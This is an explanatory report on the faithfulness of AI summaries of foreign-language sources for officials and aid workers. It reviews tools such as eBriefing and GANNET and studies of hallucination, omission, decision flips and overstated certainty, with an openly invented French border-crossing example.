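# Faithfulness of AI summaries of foreign-language sources for decision makers

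## Briefs made from foreign-language sources, and what faithfulness means

*A Survey on Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) defines cross-lingual summarization as producing a summary in one language of a document written in another, such as an English summary of a Chinese document. The definition also includes summaries of several documents at once. *NCLS* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the existing methods as two programs in a chain, one to summarize and one to translate. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chat assistants, can do both in response to a single request.

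A brief is a short text written so that readers such as officials, military commanders, aid workers and executives can decide or act without reading the sources. When the sources are in a foreign language, these readers usually cannot read them, so they depend entirely on the brief.

### Who uses such briefs

The European Commission offers two tools of this kind to EU institutions, national administrations and other eligible bodies, including NGOs. According to the Commission's *Multilingual Services@EC*, eSummary (2023) shortens a document and, through a link to the Commission's translation engine, covers all 24 official EU languages and several others, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. eBriefing (2024) drafts policy briefings and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when the Commission described it. A policy officer uploads up to ten documents in any language and enters the topics to cover. The tool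 returns a first draft with main messages, questions and answers, and background, according to leaflets from the Commission's *AI@EC Network*.

The US State Department has used separate tools for translation and summarization. Nextgov's *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy* (2024) reported translation software for news and a pilot project for summarizing diplomatic cables, the formal reports that diplomats send from their posts. Summaries are appealing because department staff write so many cables, an average of 6,300 a day in 2023 according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by TMF, the federal fund that paid for the department's chat tool.

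Intelligence agencies have relied on machine translation for longer. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, describe a routine called scanning, in which US analysts who know the subject but not the language read machine translations of foreign texts and pick out the ones worth a human translator's time. More recently, the CIA tested 300 AI projects in one year, some of them in translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. A 2026 Semafor headline reads *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*.

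Data Friendly Space runs GANNET, a system for humanitarian work that retrieves passages from a collection of sources and uses a language model to write situation reports from them. Its reports on Sudan are for analysts and field workers, and cover topics including economic conditions, security and displacement (Paris Peace Forum, *GANNET*, 2025). Humanitarian documents come in many languages, and ReliefWeb's *Unlocking the Power of AI for Humanitarians* describes a multilingual collection of them that Data Friendly Space built. Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) is an insider account of what went wrong when GANNET was deployed in Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. It does not mention translation, so its cases are evidence about summarizing from many sources, not about working across languages.

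### A reader who cannot check

Readers of a cross-lingual brief can't check it against the source if they don't know the source's language, whereas an executive who doubts an English summary of an English contract can read the contract. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as decision makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service. Decision makers who rely on a cross-lingual brief also delegate the reading of the source.

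Few colleagues can read the original. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) gives some figures, though they are old. In 2016, fewer than 500 people across the three British armed services had a professional working level in a foreign language. In 2023, only three of the eight active-duty formations of US Army special operations forces met their language target.

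Martindale and Carpuat measured how well people judge a foreign text through machine translation. Twenty-six US intelligence analysts with little or no Persian read machine-translated reader comments from Persian news sites. Twelve of them used Meta's neural translation system, NLLB-200. When they had only its output to go on, they correctly judged whether a comment was for or against the country or group in question in 70.5% of cases. They were right 67.7% of the time when the translation was poor and 72.5% when it was good, so they misjudged more than a quarter of cases even with a good translation. This is evidence about translation alone, from systems older than today's language models, and short colloquial comments are about as hard as such texts get.

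In that routine a mistake has limited effect, because a human translator works on every text the analysts keep before any of it enters a report. Martindale and Carpuat advise against dropping that step, but a brief that goes straight to a decision maker skips it. The Commission's advice to staff is not quite consistent on this point. Its leaflet on eTranslation, the translation engine, warns that machine translation conveys only the general meaning and that crucial details need a professional translator. Its leaflet on eSummary, which depends on the same engine for other languages, suggests that a summary might be enough on its own.

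Translation errors can also harm the people whose words are translated. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* draws on the group's casework with asylum seekers. The group reports that officials often deny asylum applications over "inconsistencies" that machine translation created. This is an advocacy group's testimony, and it again concerns only translation.

### Faithfulness, factuality and four kinds of distortion

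A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, whereas a statement is factual if it agrees with the world. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the GANNET system took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis reporting, and the propaganda reached its analytical output before human reviewers caught it. A summary that reproduced such a text perfectly would be faithful but false, and comparing it with its source would not reveal the problem.

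A hallucination is content in the output that the source does not support. An editor's note to Mahanta and Johnson's article instead defines it as a false or misleading response presented as certain fact, which means checking the output against the world rather than the source. Under the source-based definition, even a true statement is a hallucination if the model added it. That definition is more useful for a brief because the reader assumes every sentence comes from the source.

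An omission is source content that the reader needed but the summary left out. Every summary leaves things out, so identifying an omission requires knowing what the reader has to decide. For example, GANNET's reports covered both Gaza and the West Bank but merged them into a single picture, leaving out the difference between them, which people allocating aid needed to know.

Misattribution assigns a statement or position to the wrong speaker or source. GANNET once cited a UNICEF appeal document for information that came from a similar report on Cameroon. Overall similarity scores are poor at catching such errors. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) separate omission from misrepresentation in summaries of European Parliament debates, and note that a summary can reverse a speaker's position and still score well.

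A framing shift is a change in emphasis, tone, certainty or assigned responsibility, and it can happen even when each stated fact is correct. Mahanta and Johnson give the example of troops called "occupation forces" in one source and the "Israeli military" in another, where the summarizer has to choose a term.

### An invented example

The statement below is invented, including the border crossing and the official in it. Its reader is an aid agency's logistics chief, who knows no French and must decide whether to send trucks.

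> Le ministère de l'Intérieur indique que le poste-frontière de Tarsel pourrait rouvrir aux convois humanitaires le 14 mars, à condition que le déminage de la route d'accès soit achevé. Le poste accueillerait alors au plus 40 camions par jour. La préfète de la région, Anna Velk, s'est opposée à cette date, qu'elle juge prématurée.

In English:

> The Ministry of the Interior says that the Tarsel border crossing could reopen to humanitarian convoys on 14 March if mine clearance on the access road is complete. It would then admit at most 40 trucks a day. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, has opposed this date, which she considers premature.

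The statement contains a hedge ("could"), a condition (the mine clearance), a date, a number and a named dissenter. Here are five briefs of it, one faithful and four faulty.

| Type | Brief | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The Interior Ministry says the Tarsel crossing could reopen to aid convoys on 14 March, for at most 40 trucks a day, if mine clearance on the access road is complete. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, opposes the date as premature. | Only the wording |
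| Hallucination | The Interior Ministry says the Tarsel crossing could reopen to aid convoys on 14 March, for at most 40 trucks a day under army escort, if mine clearance on the access road is complete. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, opposes the date as premature. | The source contains no escort |
| Omission | The Interior Ministry says the Tarsel crossing could reopen to aid convoys on 14 March, for at most 40 trucks a day. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, opposes the date as premature. | The condition is missing |
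| Misattribution | The regional prefect, Anna Velk, says the Tarsel crossing could reopen to aid convoys on 14 March, for at most 40 trucks a day, if mine clearance on the access road is complete. The Interior Ministry opposes the date as premature. | The ministry and the prefect have traded positions |
| Framing shift | The Interior Ministry says the Tarsel crossing is on course to reopen to aid convoys on 14 March, for as many as 40 trucks a day, once mine clearance on the access road is complete. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, opposes the date as premature. | A possibility has become an expectation, and a ceiling sounds like an offer |

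All four faulty briefs contain the right date, the right number and both parties' names, so a checker who compared only those items with the French would pass all four. The types are also less distinct than the table suggests. A strict reader could call "on course" a hallucination, since nothing in the French supports it.

### Why errors from memory are a different measurement

Some published hallucination rates come from tests in which a model answers questions without a source document and testers check the answers against real-world facts. These tests measure the factuality of what the model recalls from training. When writing a brief, however, the model has to report the contents of a document the user has supplied.

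A model can be faithful to a source and still do badly on a memory test, or the reverse. A model with no mention of Tarsel in its training data can still copy "40 trucks" correctly from the page. Now suppose that the crossing handled 60 trucks a day before it closed, and that a second model learned this from news articles in its training data. If it writes 60 in the brief, it has replaced the ministry's figure with its own. A memory test might mark 60 as correct, but for the logistics chief it is a hallucination, and it hides the fact that the ministry is offering less than before. A memory test also can't measure omission, because it has no source to leave anything out of. Models that often guess when answering from memory may well misreport documents too, but the rate of one can't be inferred from the rate of the other.

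The Commission's description of eBriefing shows that its designers had this distinction in mind. The tool is meant to draw only on the uploaded documents and add nothing the model learned in training. That is a sensible aim for facts, but the model cannot avoid using its training altogether. It can read French only because of that training, which also gives it expectations about what interior ministries usually announce.

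Good results on other multilingual tasks are no better evidence that a brief will be faithful. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on labeling posts and news reports for human rights violations, with instructions in different languages. Gemini-Flash-2.0's results changed little across languages, while Mistral-7B's varied widely. These findings are useful for monitoring work, but the task required only yes-or-no labels, so it didn't test whether models report dates and speakers correctly.

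### How translation and compression lose information

Translation loses information because languages divide up meaning differently. In the Tarsel statement, the hedge depends on the ending of one verb. *Pourrait rouvrir* means "could reopen", but without the last two letters of *pourrait* the phrase means "will be able to reopen". Sometimes even the correct word loses information. To a French reader, a *préfète* is the central government's representative in the region, so her objection comes from inside the state. "Prefect" suggests little of this to most English readers, who may take her for a local politician.

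Ambiguity is another source of loss. Martindale and Carpuat give the example of a short Persian word that can mean "who" or "when". An older, rule-based system that US agencies still use prints both meanings, separated by a slash. A system that writes smooth English has to pick one, and the reader never learns that the other was possible.

Summaries leave out information by design. eSummary can shorten a text to as little as a tenth of its length, and the software selects what to keep. Hedges and conditions are especially easy to lose because they are grammatically optional. Without the clause about mine clearance, for example, the sentence would still be complete and sensible. Human analysts' finished reports also leave things out. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* lists what they tend to omit, including the rival hypotheses the analysts considered and the biases they weighed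 in their sources.

When translation and summarization run one after the other, their losses add up and are hard to trace. Zhu and colleagues call this error propagation. If the translation step turns *pourrait* ("could") into "will", a summarizer working from the English will faithfully repeat "will", and checking the brief against the English translation won't reveal the error.

Older machine translation systems produced broken sentences, which readers distrusted. Neural systems write better but carry a greater risk of output that has little to do with the input. Martindale and Carpuat point out that a user who doesn't know the source language can judge a translation only by how well it reads and how plausible it seems in context, the two qualities language models are best at producing. Mahanta and Johnson warn that aid workers may mistake fluency for accuracy. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup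 of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, raises the same worry about analysts, who may give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative. Both warnings are professional judgments, not measurements, but the Tarsel briefs make them easy to believe. All five read equally well, and the one containing "on course" sounds, if anything, the best informed.

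## Deciding which errors would change a decision

The number of errors in a brief does not determine whether it leads its reader to the right action. Whoever commissions a brief should therefore first write down who will decide, by when, between which options, and what the choice depends on. For the Tarsel statement, such a note might say that by 11 March the logistics chief must either load 30 trucks for the crossing or leave them on their present route. The trucks will use the crossing if it will be open to convoys on 14 March and can take all 30.

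The note shows which parts of the French text must be accurate in the brief: the hedge, the condition, the date, the ceiling of 40 trucks, and which official said what. The prefect's first name matters much less.

### A severity scale

Three grades are enough for most purposes:

- A minor error leaves both the decision and the reader's reasons for it as they were.
- A major error leaves the decision standing but changes the reader's confidence, preparations or follow-up questions.
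- A consequential error would change what a reasonable reader decides.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful test for assigning the grades. To sort the facts in company reports, a language model considered whether removing a fact would change how a reader interprets the main news. A checker can extend the test to invented and altered content by asking whether the reader would choose differently if the source's version replaced the brief's.

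The table applies this to the four faulty Tarsel briefs and to one more error, a wrong number. The second reader is a diplomat who must decide which official to lobby for the reopening.

| Error | Logistics chief with 30 trucks | Diplomat |
|---|---|---|
| Invented army escort | Minor, but consequential if her agency refuses to travel with soldiers | Minor |
| Missing mine-clearance condition | Consequential: she has no reason to ask about mines before loading | Major: the diplomat lobbies the right person without knowing about the mines |
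| Ministry and prefect swapped | Consequential: the ministry seems to oppose the date, so the trucks stay put | Consequential: the diplomat lobbies the ministry, which proposed the date |
| "On course to reopen" | Major: she still knows about the mines but may prepare too early | Major: lobbying seems less urgent |
| "At most 60 trucks" instead of 40 | Minor, but consequential if she has 50 trucks | Minor |

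Some of these grades depend on facts that are not in the source, such as the size of the fleet or the agency's policy on soldiers. A translator or a checking program can find the discrepancy, but someone who knows the decision has to grade it.

Medical researchers have already tied errors to actions in this way. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, counted missing information as an omission only if safe and effective care required it. Grading errors by their potential for harm can also give a different picture from counting them. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The summaries contained invented information and left out relevant findings, but the average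 error had little potential for harm. Even when the average is low, a single serious error can be enough to cause harm.

Such grading is still rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarization research, cites a review of 30 studies. Only one of them analyzed the risk to patients from a model's errors, and 87% used only English text.

### How often compression flips a decision

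A severity grade is a prediction about what a reader would do. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on decisions directly by comparing decisions made from full documents with those made from summaries. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. The documents came from the S&P 100, a group of large US companies, in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025.

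For the main comparison, GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, or between 4% and 5% of its original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then stood in for the investor. Each used either the full text or the bullets to estimate the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5% over the next quarter ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull"), or end up somewhere in between ("neutral"). The researchers ran each model on each text three times and averaged its answers.

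They used two measures. A decision flip occurs when the most probable outcome after reading the summary differs from the most probable outcome after reading the full source. The flip rate is the share of documents for which this happens. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities move, whether or not the top outcome changes. It is half the sum of the absolute changes:

distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

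Suppose the full text gives probabilities of 0.2 for bear, 0.3 for neutral and 0.5 for bull, and the summary gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The changes are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, and the distance is half of that, 0.3. The top outcome has also changed from bull to bear, which counts as a flip. If the top outcome changed for 3 documents out of 10, the flip rate would be 30%.

The two measures can disagree. A summary that gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 moves the probabilities by 0.1 without causing a flip. If the full text gives 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46, a summary that swaps the last two figures causes a flip at a distance of only 0.02. A flip rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish a change between nearly tied options from a complete reversal.

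Models also change their answers when the text stays the same, so the researchers had the two decision models reread the full documents and counted those changes too. The table gives averages over the two models.

| Text given to the decision model | Filings: flip rate | Filings: mean distance | Calls: flip rate | Calls: mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document, read again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
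| Summary from a plain prompt | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| Summary from a prompt that asks for context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| Two models' summaries merged | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| Audited choice between two summaries | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

Summaries written with a plain prompt flipped the decision more than four times as often as rereading did. Programs that shorten a text by deleting words with little information did worse, with flip rates between 41% and 60%. In a test on 150 documents with limits of 5 to 40 bullets, longer summaries moved the probabilities less, but even 40-bullet summaries flipped decisions much more often than rereading did.

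The choice of summarizer also mattered. Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that pairs of models led to the same decision on only about 75% of documents, on average. Some models pushed decisions in a bearish direction and others in a bullish one. An official who always receives briefs from the same model could therefore get briefs that consistently tilt one way, and would have no others to compare them with.

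### Lost caveats

Omissions caused much of the damage. Lee and colleagues broke the source documents into single facts and had a model sort them into three groups: headline facts, which carry the main news; context, which affects how to read a headline fact (a caveat, a comparison, an offsetting result); and boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in their summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost less context because the calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

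A summarizer that ranks facts by how important each looks on its own will tend to keep the possible reopening in the Tarsel statement, which is a headline fact, and omit the mine clearance, which is context. The plain prompt may have encouraged this by requiring exactly one fact per bullet, which separated each result from its qualification.

To check whether the missing context caused the flips, the researchers added omitted facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision and ran the decision model on them again. Restoring context brought back the original decision for 37% of the flipped filings, compared with 16% to 19% when they restored the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For earnings calls the gap was narrower, at 33% against 19% to 27%. Missing context therefore caused some of the flips, but most remained after it was restored, so there must also have been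 other causes, such as the selection of headline facts.

The prompt that asked for context applied this lesson in advance by describing the decision the reader would have to make from the bullets alone and requiring each number to keep the comparison that gave it meaning. Flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, but the drop on earnings calls was small enough to be chance. The prompt changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from describing the decision. Still, adding a sentence about the brief's purpose takes almost no effort.

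Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI tools for reading scientific literature should tell readers how much they removed and how easily a reader could recover it. Recovery is hard for a reader who doesn't know the source language, even with the original attached.

### Auditing several candidate summaries

Lee and colleagues also tried a method that uses disagreements between summarizers. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarized the document with the prompt that asks for context. An agent, meaning a model that can run searches and act on the results, then looked for points where the two summaries differed. It made at least four checks, each time searching the source for the relevant terms and reading short passages around them. It then chose the summary with the lower risk of overclaiming or, if the risks were similar, the one that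 covered more of the important passages.

In one case, the source was an earnings call by the defense company Lockheed Martin. Management said Golden Dome, a potential source of new business, was too unsettled to put a figure on, and warned that some older programs could have further problems. One summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of new upside and omitted the warning. The other kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. Gemini later reached a neutral decision from both the full source and the chosen summary, but a bullish one from the rejected summary.

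The agent could choose a summary but not edit it, because in early trials editing tended to break the context that the summaries had preserved. Having a second model polish a brief may cause the same problem.

The audit produced the lowest flip rates in the table, but its advantage over the context prompt alone was not statistically significant. It also cost more, about twice as much for earnings calls, so improving the prompt is the better first step. About one decision in five still flipped with the audited summaries, roughly three times the rate from rereading.

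A flip shows that the summary and the source support different decisions, but not which decision is better. When the researchers used the audited summaries in a commercial forecasting product, its predictions of share returns matched actual returns somewhat better than when it used the full documents. Readers should know that a brief that improves on its source in this way is no longer faithful, though it may be valuable.

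### Flips across languages

The flip rates don't transfer directly to foreign-language briefs. The documents were English reports from large companies. The summaries were extremely short, keeping less than 5% of the text, while the Commission's eSummary tool keeps at least 10%. Models made the decisions, and people might be more skeptical, although *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

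No published study seems to have measured how often decisions change when people read a brief in one language instead of its source in another. The closest result outside English comes from *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), a study conducted entirely in Japanese. The researchers labeled 74 long medical videos, 64 as misleading and 10 as sound, and had a model label the same videos as real or fake. The model identified 63 of the 64 misleading videos when given full transcripts, but 32 when given summaries.

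The summaries helped the model recognize eight of the reliable videos instead of four, so summarizing pushed its verdicts toward "real" in general. This is possibly because the summaries left out the speakers' hesitations and emotional language, while technical terms and the names of institutions stood out more. A rambling sales pitch may then look like an orderly medical explanation. Extracting the health-related sentences in their original wording worked better than rewriting them, and the model caught 55 of the 64. Both the summarizer (Qwen2, with 7 billion parameters) and the classifier were small, older models, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

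A change of language can alter a model's judgment even without a summary. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tested models that choose the better of two answers. Translating the material into Chinese changed the verdict in 12.9% of cases on the question set where the models had been most accurate in English. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) gives an example of a change that could flip a human decision. An "allegation" became a stated fact depending on whether translation or summarization came first.

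There is some evidence that compression is the larger problem. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), three models summarized text from screenshots in ten languages. Their faithfulness scores barely differed between languages, but their hallucination scores got much worse when they had to compress the text severely. However, each summary was in the same language as its source, so the test did not cover summarizing across languages. A model also assigned the scores, and most were so close to the maximum that small differences would have been hard to detect.

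Lee and colleagues' method would extend fairly easily to translation. One group, who know French, would decide from the full French text, a second from a full English translation, and a third from the English brief. Differences between the first two groups' decisions would suggest that translation had affected them, and differences between the last two groups' decisions would suggest that compression had.

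### Summaries that broaden scientific findings

Officials often need briefs on research, where lost limits are a well-documented problem. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from, all from leading English-language journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader:

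- A claim about a specific group or quantity becomes a general one, as when a result for the patients in a trial turns into a statement about a treatment.
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense fact ("lowered" becomes "lowers").
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one case, a study concluded that a diabetes drug, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and added a safety claim that was not in the original conclusion. These errors could be consequential for a health ministry deciding whether to fund the drug.

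Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of these kinds. When models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 for Llama 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 for DeepSeek, all tested in March 2025. The number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 31, which was not significantly different from that for the originals. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Brevity alone did not account for the broad claims. Experts who had summarized 100 full medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, broadened the findings no more than chance would explain, while summaries of the same articles by three GPT and DeepSeek models had almost five times the experts' odds of containing a broad claim.

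Prompting the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of an overly broad claim. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but advises taking its conclusions with "a grain of salt". One reason for caution is that Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes of wording, which differ in how serious they are on the severity scale. A change from past to present tense will usually be minor. New recommendations are more dangerous because they prescribe an action, but they were rare in the four older models for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown. With the simple prompt, each model turned a description into a recommendation in only 3 to 6 of 200 abstracts, and the opposite change was more common. The headline rates therefore include many changes that would not affect a decision.

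Nobody appears to have repeated the study exactly. The closest later test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured whether models preserve the certainty of English scientific and medical text. In a test on 500 whole abstracts, designed to resemble a literature review, five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. They raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. These were mostly small models, but larger ones also changed the certainty when they rewrote single findings as news: GPT-5.4 in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it, so the direction of the error depends on the model.

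The results of this test conflict with some of the practical advice from 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, because broad claims were less common there. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made distortions of certainty more common. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommended Claude, but a newer Claude model had the second-highest distortion rate on abstracts among the five models. An instruction against unsupported content reduced distortion in this test, though it had increased it earlier. The studies measure different things, since a claim can become more certain without becoming broader, but a setting that reduces one kind of error while increasing the other is not a safe default.

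An explicit instruction to preserve certainty reduced the bias toward overstatement the most. With the other instructions added, rewrites raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but around 40% of them still changed it.

A brief can also be faithful to a paper's abstract and still overstate the study. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Abstracts are often the only part of a foreign-language paper that is free to read.

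## Choosing how to get from source text to brief

To turn the Tarsel statement into a brief, a system has to translate and shorten it, in either order or both at once. The order determines which mistakes a later step can repair and what material a checker will have.

### The four routes

Translating first means turning the whole French text into English and then summarizing the English. The translation has to be good, because the summarizer never receives the French. But this route leaves the fullest record. A reviewer who knows only English can compare the brief with the translation and find anything the summarizer dropped or invented, and a French speaker can check the translation, even months later.

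Summarizing first produces a French summary of perhaps 50 words, and a second step translates it into English. The summarizer has the original wording, including the conditional verb, but must pick out what matters in a language it may handle less well than English. Anything it drops will also be missing from the English version. The logistics chief can't read the French summary kept as a record, but a French-speaking colleague can compare it with the source in minutes, and a professional translation of 50 words costs far less than one of ten pages.

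A model can also read the French and write the English brief in one step. This avoids carrying forward errors from an intermediate text, but it leaves no intermediate text to inspect. If "could reopen" comes out as "will reopen", nobody can tell whether the model misread the verb or dropped the hedge while shortening the sentence.

Some briefs pass through a pivot language. A ministry in Paris might get a French brief of a Khmer decree by way of English, because its tools handle Khmer and English better than Khmer and French. For a reader of English, a pivot through English is the same as translating first. For anyone else it adds another translation, which can lose a distinction that English doesn't make. In an example from *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a chain of models working in English was asked, in Malay, what Malays usually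 eat first when they break their fast in Ramadan. The chain reached the right answer, "dates", but the final step had only the English word to go on and translated it into Malay as *tarikh*, a date on the calendar.

Routes that rely on machine translation are not available for every language. *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) aimed to produce French summaries of texts in Kirundi and Pidgin, but found no suitable system for translating either language into French.

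### A comparison in 24 languages

*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* compares three of these routes. The researchers took 200 English news articles with expert-written summaries and machine-translated the set into 24 languages. Four fairly small open models then summarized the English articles in each language by each route. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, rated the results. The table gives its scores out of 5 for consistency, the quality closest to faithfulness. Languages are called high-resource or low-resource depending on how much text is available for training models.

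| Model | Languages | Summarize first | Translate first | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | High-resource | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Low-resource | 1.55 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | High-resource | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.25 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | Low-resource | 3.20 | 2.02 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | High-resource | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Low-resource | 4.02 | 4.01 | 4.08 |
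| gpt-oss-20b | High-resource | 4.32 | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low-resource | 3.50 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Going from source text to brief in one step scored best with Qwen3.5-9B and with Tiny-Aya-Global, a small model trained for many languages. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better in two stages. Most of the margins are narrow. With Qwen3.5-9B, the route changed the score by less than 0.1, while scores were about 0.5 lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The choice of model mattered even more. In low-resource languages, Qwen3.5-9B scored more than two points higher than Qwen3.5-2B on every route.

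Translating first did badly in a few cases, especially with Tiny-Aya-Global in low-resource languages. The researchers suspect that errors in translating a whole article carried over into the summary, the error propagation that Zhu and colleagues described.

The same model could also make different mistakes in different languages. One article mentioned the semifinals of the Scottish Cup. The German summary got this right, but the Hungarian one changed it to the final, and the Turkish one changed it to the semifinal of a "Champions Cup".

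### Why the results don't transfer directly to briefs

These tests go from English into other languages, while an English brief on a foreign source goes the other way. In the benchmark, summarizing first lets the model condense the text in English, its strongest language, and then translate only a short summary. With a foreign source, neither staged route has both advantages. Translating first lets the model condense in English but requires a translation of the whole document. Summarizing first keeps the translation short, but the model has to condense in the foreign language. The staged route that wins in the benchmark may therefore not be the better one for an English brief.

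*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It compared summarizing English articles directly in 12 Southeast Asian languages with summarizing them in English and then translating the summaries. For SEA-LION-v4-27B, a model adapted to the region, the two-step method raised chrF scores by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones. chrF counts the letter sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, and the model scored around 30 out of 100. Han and colleagues suggest that summarizing and translating at once often causes lost content or hallucinations, but chrF can't show whether that happened here.

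In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) found the opposite when models translated an article into English, summarized it and translated the summary back. They compared this method with summarizing directly in the source language, using Aya-Expanse 32B and Gemma-3 27B on 13 languages, including Burmese, Somali and Armenian. Translating through English lowered Aya-Expanse's scores in all 13 languages, in Burmese from 23.9 to 8.1, and lowered Gemma's in every language but Lao.

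This is weaker evidence against translating first than it looks. A brief for an English reader doesn't need translation back into Burmese, which requires the model to write good Burmese rather than just understand it. The measure, ROUGE-L, also rewards word sequences shared with a reference summary, and a text that has passed through English may use different words for the same facts. One practical drawback of translating was that Gemma nearly always added English remarks about its translation, which the researchers had to strip out.

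Few studies test the direction a brief needs. In *Cross-Lingual Abstractive Summarization for Marathi*, Dani and Sathe (2026) trained a translation model to write English summaries directly from Marathi documents. It clearly outperformed two older multilingual models they trained on the same data. However, the reference summaries in their main test set averaged only 12 words, about the length of a headline, and the researchers didn't compare the model with a staged route.

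### Factual errors in one-step summaries

None of these studies had people count factual errors. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, did, though only for one-step summaries. Many-to-many summarization means summarizing documents in any of several languages into any of the others, or into the same one. They tested 18 models on news, encyclopedia articles, dialogues, how-to guides and technical texts in English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian. Human evaluators then checked summaries of 100 documents by GPT-4 and two open models for four kinds of error:

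- a hallucinated event
- a wrong detail of a real event, such as 60 trucks instead of 40
- a wrong predicate, such as a ministry opposing a date it had proposed
- a wrong entity, such as the prefect in place of the ministry

The table shows the percentage of summaries with each kind. The "tuned" versions had extra training on about 19,500 examples of documents with summaries.

| Model | Hallucination | Wrong detail | Wrong predicate | Wrong entity |
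|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| LLaMa-2-13B | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| LLaMa-2-13B, tuned | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Vicuna-13B-16k | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Vicuna-13B-16k, tuned | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

All of these models are now old, so the rates are out of date, but the effects of the extra training are still worth knowing. It raised LLaMa-2's score for word overlap with reference summaries from 21.5 to 37.7, and GPT-4o also rated the tuned model's summaries as more relevant. But hallucinations and wrong details became more common in both open models, while wrong entities became rarer. Wang and colleagues think the models learned to add material from the training data, because people who write summaries often include background that isn't in the document. Buyers of a system specially trained for summaries should ask for error counts as well as overlap scores.

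### Where the errors arise inside the model

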